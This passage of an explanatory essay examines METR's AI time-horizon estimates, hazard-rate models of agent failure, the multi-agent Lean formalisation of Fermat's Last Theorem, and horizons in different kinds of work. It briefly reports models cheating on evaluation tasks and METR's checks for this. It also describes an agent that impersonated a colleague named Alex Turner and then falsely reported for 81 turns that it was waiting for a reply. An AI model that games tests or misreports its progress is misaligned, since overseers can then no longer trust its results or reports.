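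That interval, from just under three hours to just over 12, still overlaps heavily with the one for Opus 4.6. Even so, which model is better is more certain than the length of either horizon, because both models attempted the same tasks, while the intervals show how much the estimates could change with an entirely new set.

Long tasks are scarce partly because timing people on them is expensive. Suppose METR wanted four successful timings of one 40-hour task, and half the attempts failed after taking just as long. It would have to pay for 320 hours of skilled work, about an eighth of all the human hours behind the 2025 paper. In practice METR estimated the lengths of most of its long tasks, so its times are least reliable in the range where it also has the fewest tasks.

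With so little data at the top of the range, small choices in the calculation can noticeably change the estimated horizon. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks lie to the left of the point where the curve crosses 50%, so a shallower curve crosses 50% further to the right. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

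Even very short tasks affect the top of the scale. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a task that should be trivial. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few failures count heavily and make the whole fitted curve shallower. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed everything under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were better. METR (2026) describes a related limitation of the method. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

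Barry also tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter, and most stayed inside METR's intervals.

In April 2026, Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The following month, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, and its reading of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is best taken as a lower limit. The new suite of November 2026 extends the scale but uses estimated human times for the added tasks, so the "working week" of GPT-6 Astra depends on the kind of figure that Barry found least reliable. Kinniment and colleagues also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their report.

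### Which tasks, and which passes count

Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice about curves. During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and shash42 counted just 14 tasks of that length in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours. Most of those six were hacking contests. With six different tasks of that length, its horizon could have been well over an hour.

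The estimate for Opus 4.6 is just as sensitive, at longer task lengths. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train a model on them. When METR recalculated its estimates using only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the estimate fell so far simply because a few tasks have a large effect on it.

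| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before the March 2026 correction | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

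All these figures lie within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just does. Every adjustment in the table lowers the estimate, so the true value is probably below 12 hours, unless the failed human attempts offset these reductions.

Developers can also influence the results without seeing the tasks, because the topics are public. shash42 points out that many of the tasks that take around one to four hours involve cybersecurity or machine learning engineering, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons anyway. If so, METR's chart shows progress where the companies are trying hardest, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work.

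Models also sometimes cheat on the tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs for its reviewers. In the January 2026 revision, it also rewrote or dropped tasks that were easy to cheat on. Scoring a cheated run as a pass gives the model credit for work it did not do, while scoring it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly. Because there are so few long tasks, the scoring of a handful of runs can noticeably change the horizon.

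### What survives a change of method

METR's main reply to its critics is that the exponential trend does not depend on these details. shash42 had recovered the trend from each model's overall score, without looking at which tasks the model passed, and suspected that the logistic curve produces it almost automatically. The METR researcher in the discussion fitted a quite different curve, which matched some models badly, and still got exponential growth. Another commenter dropped the fixed curve and estimated success at each task length using only tasks of similar length. The uncertainty intervals were wider, but the trend was similar. These checks answer the charge that the curve creates the trend, but not the complaint about the scale, because they all still measure progress by how long tasks take humans.

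shash42 also suspected that success falls neatly with task length only because the suite includes so many tasks of a few seconds. A reader removed those tasks and found almost the same slope, though length now explained about half of the variation in success instead of more than four fifths. One of METR's researchers replied that this is bound to happen when the range is narrower. In a suite made up entirely of 47-minute tasks, length would explain nothing at all. That is a fair answer, but it also means that length is a good guide to difficulty across the whole range from seconds to hours, and a much weaker one for choosing between a five-minute task and a 20-minute task.

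The growth rate does change when the horizon is defined differently. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. The new measure's advantage is that it compares models with people directly. But it depends on how often the testers failed, and METR thinks many of them failed because of how it paid them. The horizon is also the point where the model's reliability curve crosses the testers', and a small improvement can move that point a long way if the curves have similar slopes. The result is therefore better evidence that the growth rate depends on the definition than that the true doubling time is 1.9 months.

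Similar trends on other benchmarks offer some support, though less than their number suggests. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), argued in a reply to readers that many of those benchmarks share METR's weaknesses. Their figures for how long humans take to complete the tasks are often guesses, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them, so the benchmarks could easily all be wrong in the same way.

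There is good evidence for the rate of growth on one kind of work, software tasks that a program can score. On these tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period and the task suite. The exact horizon for a single model is much less certain, and the "12 hours" estimate for Opus 4.6 means little without its uncertainty interval.

Better data on task length would not show how much each doubling matters. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that calling a new model a big leap or a small step requires a scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property, because each measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. Going from 20-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks may matter far more than going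 from 20 minutes to 40 did, or it may matter less, even though both steps are the same height on METR's chart.

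## Whether short tasks add up to long ones

A 40-hour task can be harder than two separate 20-hour tasks because its second half starts from the results of the first, including any mistakes. A system that is good at 20-hour tasks may therefore not be nearly ready for a 40-hour one.

Suppose a job has ten steps and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For a hundred steps, it is 0.6%. If the system notices and repairs half of its mistakes, 2.5% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing rises to 78% for ten steps and 8% for a hundred.

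A system that repairs half its mistakes would have the same success rates as one that makes half as many and repairs none. We can't tell the two apart just by looking at which jobs succeed, but they would perform very differently on work where mistakes are hard to notice.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate: for each minute of human work in a task, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and an agent's 50% horizon then works like a half-life. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length, the chance of success is

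S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A system with a 12-hour horizon would have a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from setting S(t) equal to p and taking logarithms:

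t = h · log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8 the logarithm is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99 it is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

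The model also implies a delay between a system's first successes at tasks of a given length and reliable work at that length. The 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a difference of about six doublings. Using the seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 paper, Ord put the delay at about four years. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, it would be 22 months.

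Ord thought the constant-hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own success curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the measured gap between the two horizons is usually wider than the model predicts. Across the models in the 2025 paper, METR found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter. The gap was wider still for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. Part of that difference may come from the fitting mistake that METR corrected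 in March 2026.

METR's human testers didn't fit the constant-hazard model either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so under a constant hazard they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks. They succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at going back to correct their mistakes. He also gave a more mundane explanation, that the graph combines stronger and weaker testers, and noted that the same kind of mixing could affect the results for AI.

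### Do agents become safer as they go on?

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant hazard with one that can change during the task. He started from a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents show anything similar on long tasks.

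He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, its curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The new number, k, sets how the hazard changes during a task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

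Hamilton found k below 1 for every model in METR's data. The best models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, and the human testers had 0.37. Newer models had much lower hazards overall, but k did not clearly fall as models improved. If the fits are right, developers have made mistakes rarer without giving agents the human pattern, in which someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Hamilton warned against relying too heavily on this result, because the older models failed so early that their curves contain little information.

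In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He changed his mind because k was clearly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a k similar to other models'. He had expected it to be low, like the human testers', because Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon.

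The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, the formulas give the following, with METR's curve drawn for β = 0.6, the value in the earlier example:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 25% | 6% |
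| METR's success curve, β = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 35% | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 35% | 20% |

The last two curves are nearly the same for long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ about sixfold. The difference is larger with the curves Hamilton fitted. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is then a twentieth of the one from METR's formula. The data don't favour either curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven language models and METR's formula for another seven. He estimated that METR would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at high reliability, and its current suite has 228. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible to him before considering the data, but he calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

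METR expects the horizons at higher reliability levels, such as 99%, to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% ones. That may be true, because if the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape as the horizon grows, the horizons at every reliability level grow by the same factor. But the trend is little help to someone who needs 99% reliability and doesn't know whether the current horizon is ten minutes or 37 seconds.

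### Why a set of different tasks can't settle it

Hamilton's result can also be explained without any change in the hazard. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for a system and half are hard, and that its hazard is constant on both kinds, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. It will succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the second figure would be the square of the first, or 20%. It is higher because the system fails nearly all the hard tasks within four hours, while it still succeeds on most of the easy ones at eight. Somebody who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that the system's hazard falls as a task goes on.

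*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that when METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it does for most models, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly. So can a mixture in which every task has a rising hazard. A fitted Weibull k is only a lower limit on the k within each task, so a value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied between tasks, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for the best models.

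Repeated runs at the same task can help show whether the hazard, the risk of failure at each moment, stays constant during a task, while adding more tasks would not. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run at an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, the two short runs will both succeed less often than the long run does, because the second run starts again at the riskiest point. If the hazard rises, they will both succeed more often.

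Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards in any version of the analysis. On the original suite, the results pointed to rising hazards for all five of the strongest models tested. The evidence was weaker on the larger suite, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the results pointed to rising hazards for none of the ten strongest models. So Ord changed his mind because of a pattern that differences between tasks can produce on their own, though the case for rising hazards is not strong either.

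Even the repeated-run test assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data. Zhao tested this on long chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. The same steps were harder for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when they were part of the longer chain. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48.

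Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even bigger drop, of 32 percentage points, between 48-step and 96-step chains. This fits Ngo's argument that a long task gives a model more to respond to at every step. The experiment shows that a long task can be harder than its individual steps would suggest, though the size of the effect may not carry over from two small models doing arithmetic to an agent building software.

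Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate fell back to about its level on short chains. To use this remedy in real work, someone or something would have to confirm that the halfway result is correct. Zhao advises test builders to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and to give systems the same task at more than one length.

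### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Records of what agents do during a task show more about how they recover from mistakes than success rates do. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six systems in which several AI agents worked together (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). For each run they recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and what the agents did next.

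The typical fatal mistake came less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, some message or result contradicted the mistake before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Something raised an alarm in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. The researchers also describe a run from another collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

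These figures can't show how often agents recover, because a run in which the agents repaired every serious mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The early position of the mistakes is also weak evidence for a falling hazard, since the researchers looked for the earliest mistake in each run. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation. In the 88 runs where its choices could be compared with those of human annotators, it chose an earlier step than the one they had marked as decisive in 37, and a later step in some others. The study does show that many failed runs already contained the information the agents needed to recover. An agent that used it would have a longer horizon without becoming better at the individual steps.

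Wang and colleagues judged that simply restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have rescued fewer of these runs, 35 of the 95. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again.

### When splitting a task helps

If errors accumulate over long tasks, an obvious response is to split them into short ones. Whether this helps depends on how the hazard changes during a task, which METR's curve can't show. Take a 12-hour task that a system finishes half the time, and split it into 12 one-hour parts, each done by a fresh copy of the system. Suppose nobody checks the parts and all of them have to be right. With a constant hazard, the chance of success is still 50%. It drops to 15% with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), because each copy has to get through the risky beginning again, and goes up to 82% with a rising hazard (k = 1.5).

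Checking each step raises the chance of finishing a long job much more than splitting the job does. The ten-step job with a 95% success rate per step has a 60% chance of being finished. If a perfect check follows each step and the system can try each step up to three times, that chance rises to 99.9%, provided the tries are independent. Real tries are not independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and three attempts at such a task are no better than one. Splitting these tasks further might make each part easy enough for the system, if somebody can find a way to split them.

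Ngo relied on splitting up the work for the longest projects on his scale, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Steven Byrnes objected that much depends on what a person is doing during a long task. He once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. That work mainly produced new concepts in his head and a sense of how they fitted together. Afterwards, if somebody suggested a weaker laser, he could list the consequences at once. It is hard to see how 40 people working for a day each could have produced that understanding. Byrnes thought following a very long novel would be much easier for AI, partly because the work can be divided up.

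Ngo accepted that AI would not match humans on all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected the dates to be closer together than people would otherwise think.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude finished a version of the project Ngo had used as his example. They translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first correct one published, into a form that a computer program called Lean can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected it to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year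 grant to do the same job and had been leading a community effort on it since 2024, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

According to the success curve, this should have been nearly impossible. If the job would take one person five years, or about 10,000 hours, a system with a one-week horizon and the β of 0.6 used above would have less than a 1% chance of finishing it. That calculation extrapolates the curve far beyond any task METR has measured, and one success doesn't establish a success rate. Still, the example shows that a horizon can badly underestimate what a system can do when the work divides easily into smaller tasks.

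How the work was split decided whether the project succeeded. In several early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab to which some of the platform's builders belong, describes the key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could see which statements still needed a proof, take one, and rely on the statements below it without reading how other agents had proved them, so no agent had to hold the whole project in memory. The agents used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem.

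Lean also supplied the reliable check that most long tasks lack. Any agent could start afresh from an accepted proof, as from the correct halfway result in Zhao's experiment. Lean could not check whether a statement was worth proving, and agents could have wasted days on a false one. So before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that this caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a mistaken claim about certain fractions. The second agent checked the objection, agreed, and dropped the plan. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents rarely acted on such evidence.

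People wrote none of the mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though a researcher occasionally told the agents what to do first.

Length alone may be less of an obstacle to such a team than to people. The classification of finite simple groups is a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put its proof at 15,000 pages. A contributor to a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought the proof was so long that it was hopeless for people to formalise, but a good challenge for AI because its arguments need far less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem. If that is right, the number of human hours such a project needs is a good guide to its cost but not to how hard it is for a machine.

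### A known proof comes with its own plan

The Fermat agents started from a proof that mathematicians had already found, which gave them a rough outline of the main parts and showed that these fit together. They still had a great deal to work out, because published proofs skip steps and rely on other published results. But someone looking for a new proof has to discover the main parts as well.

Wiles's own experience shows the difference. He presented his proof in June 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. Anthropic recounts that he was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded earlier would repair the proof. A colleague given only the broken step, without the context of Wiles's earlier attempts, might never have thought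 of it. Ngo called this kind of context helpful but not required, but he may have underrated its importance for finding a proof.

Anthropic says that recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, did produce new mathematics. In the Fermat project, by contrast, it says the verification was what was new. According to The Next Web, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

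If a known plan divides the work and each part is reliably checked, skill at short tasks can be enough to finish a project that would take people years. When the plan has to be worked out along the way, as it did with Byrnes's lidar, progress depends much more on whether an agent can notice that it is on the wrong track and recover. Two projects that would each take people 10,000 hours can differ in this way, but a forecast based only on time horizon would be the same for both.

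Even agents in the middle of a project can find it hard to judge how long the rest will take. On the morning of the fifth day, the Fermat agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main parts of the proof. Anthropic records that they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

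## Different lengths for different kinds of work

In his discussion with Ngo, Steven Byrnes argued that task length leaves out something important. He compared his month of lidar design with another month-long task, summarising a 10,000-page book. He expected language models to manage the summary soon, if they couldn't already, but thought they would never manage the original lidar research, which he believed would need new kinds of algorithms.

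Byrnes emphasized that the researcher ends the month with concepts nobody has written down. He imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a machine unlike anything described on the internet. After weeks of taking it apart and changing its mechanisms, that person could answer questions about it in one second that no language model could answer at all. Ngo's scale counts each answer as a one-second task because it measures time only from when the question is asked. Byrnes made the same point about the physicist Edward Witten, who could instantly answer many questions about string theory using intuitions built up over many years.

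Byrnes preferred to measure a task by how many months it would take to train somebody to do it, if that person had already read the whole internet. He adapted this measure from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Ngo objected that training time is a poor guide to what is hard for machines, because an untrained graduate could do many things that the AI of 2023 could not. He also thought his own scale could handle the lidar example. He argued that a month of new research takes a 1-month AGI, and that it is unfair to quiz an AI about the one device an expert has just spent a month on. This keeps Ngo's definition consistent, but it doesn't help much with predicting when AI will be able to do the research, which was what Byrnes cared about.

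Byrnes's prediction has held up poorly in mathematics. He had said that building new mathematical fields was the same kind of work as his lidar research, and AI systems have since produced new mathematics, including in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. A proof is less than a new field, though, and Byrnes could say that the algorithms did change, since developers now train their models very differently from GPT-4. AI also has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in lidar design, because a computer can check a proof.

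Another reader asked Ngo how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. Somebody replied that the word "most" in the definition settles it. It does, but the resulting t doesn't measure how much the system's ability varies between tasks, just as a country's median income doesn't measure inequality.

### How far apart the lengths are

In July 2025, METR estimated how much time horizons differ between kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, using its own software tasks and benchmarks built by others. Many of those benchmarks lacked human timings for individual tasks, so METR treated each result as noisy. The best models had horizons of between 50 minutes and a little over three hours on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's software tasks. On tests of visual computer use, in which the AI operates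 a desktop or web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or around two minutes.

But the horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software. A 40- to 100-fold gap is between five and seven doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use would be roughly two years behind. Part of the lag may have come from poor tools for reading and controlling the screen, which developers can fix faster than they can improve a model. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, at only about 0.6 doublings a year, though METR had just two years of data. One kind of work follows another after a fixed delay only if both improve at the same rate. Otherwise the gap widens every year, and knowing the date for one is little help in predicting the date for the other.

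A single model can also have very different horizons depending on how it is allowed to work. Today's models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt tested them without it by giving them mathematics problems and making them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models in this test had doubled about every nine months. METR estimated that the same model had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, with written reasoning and tools, which is roughly 90 times as long. This ratio is rough because the subjects differ and Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate the human times. A study from June 2026 also found that the horizon without written reasoning doubles far more slowly than METR's.

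Sutskever's argument about the one-second rule helps explain this. Before producing a word, a network can take only as many steps in sequence as it has layers, but once it can write the word down and read it back, the number of layers no longer limits the total. Much of the growth in METR's horizons may therefore come from models learning to use their own notes and tools well, while what they can do without them has improved more gradually.

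### Work an AI can check for itself

The longest horizons are in software that an AI can easily test as it works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) put the 50% horizon for such work at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, using only public models. The estimate applies to projects that need few new ideas, and it lets the AI spend about as much as a person would cost. This horizon is roughly 20 times the one on METR's suite, while Redwood Research had expected it to be about four times as long.

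The evidence includes two projects that would each take people between three and 30 years of work. The AI got written guidance that had taken an hour or two to prepare, and an occasional reminder to keep going or tidy its code. On each project it did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Giving credit for partial work is a looser standard than METR's. The progress is impressive, but a test with a pass mark might have scored both projects as failures because neither was complete.

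The AI wrote a large collection of tests, then repeatedly ran the program against them and fixed something that failed. It often made bad choices about what to work on next, and sometimes got confused. A bad choice wasted some time but rarely ruined the project, because the next round of tests exposed the damage. Separate copies of the AI can also write separate tests, so one copy's misunderstanding doesn't spoil all of them. The Fermat agents got the same advantage from Lean.

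Easy checking also helps earlier, during training. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works best when a program can do the scoring. But Redwood Research thinks the AI's ability to check its own work while doing a task makes more difference. Horizons are much shorter on tasks that the developer can score but the AI can't easily check than on tasks the AI can easily check itself. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anybody to check is much smaller.

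Some software is easy to test but hard to build by trial and error. A system in which many programs run at once and share data has to be thought out as a whole, and so does software that depends on a clever algorithm. Redwood Research used the same set-up on an AI research problem, improving something that experts had already optimised. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding good ideas or deciding which to pursue. The same system, with the same set-up, therefore produced months of work on one kind of project and days of work on another, although the results of both were easy to check.

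METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes much the same division, based on what METR learned from AI companies about their internal agents. When the work was to rebuild existing software, find security flaws or make a program faster, agents finished projects that take experts days or weeks. They did much worse when they had to plan strategically, act without being noticed or anticipate an opponent. The same division may apply to how quickly AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures of progress, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked automatically.

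### When a person has to judge the result

An automatic test catches only the faults somebody thought to test for. In August 2025 METR compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when people read its code, they found none of it acceptable as it stood. The usual problems were missing tests, thin documentation and untidy formatting. METR estimated that bringing a passing solution up to standard would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

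*AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) gives a similar result for SWE-bench, where maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. Counting such rejections as failures would drastically shorten a time horizon. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work whatever its length, a system that passed every test would succeed only half the time, and one that passed the tests on 80% of tasks of some length would succeed on only 40% of them. But these figures exaggerate the practical loss, since a rejected change may need only half an hour of repair, and maintainers also turn down plenty of code written by people.

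Other work has no test at all. Kinniment and colleagues included some of this work in METR's November 2026 update, and Newsroom America summarises the results, drawing on an account in MIT Technology Review. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. How far short of people this falls depends on how many designs by human researchers the same judges would have called useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring a short argument presumably takes a person minutes, yet the update also found that recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

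Anthropic researchers built a more detailed test of this kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept 92 pairs on which they felt strongly and tended to agree. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the final verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The verdicts are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were worthwhile, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

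Baig and colleagues also asked the model to judge a plan before anybody had tried it. In practice, a researcher can often run a small experiment and use the result to choose the next one, so a poor first choice matters less. A model might be better at choosing experiments this way than at judging proposals, just as AI does best in software when it gets quick and reliable feedback. If so, the 60% score would be a poor guide to how soon AI can direct research. But in the AI research problem that Redwood Research tried, the AI could easily check its results and still chose badly among its ideas, which gives some reason for doubt. It is even harder for a model to practise designing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use, because the only feedback is their opinion.

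### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their own staff use agents, which can be used to estimate a field horizon, the task length that AI handles in real delegated work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports such estimates for January to July. An AI classifier examined tasks that members of the company's research organisation had given to coding agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and didn't plot points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

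These tasks are much less tidy than METR's. A researcher at OpenAI can give an agent a half-formed idea, change the goal an hour later, and correct the agent whenever it goes wrong. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures for success without any human intervention:

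| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two success rates are enough to draw METR's success curve. If the tasks in the two bands cluster around 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve crosses 50% at about 50 minutes for March and about 2.2 hours for October. That is one doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The estimated 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These two estimates are uncertain, because they require extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks of several hours but, if the curve is right, only a little more dependable on short ones.

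The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work, even within one research organisation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

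The estimates for early 2026 give a sense of how wide the range is:

| Kind of work | 50% horizon | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Very large software projects that the AI can test itself | a month to several years | public models, March 2026 |
| METR's software tasks | about 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 |
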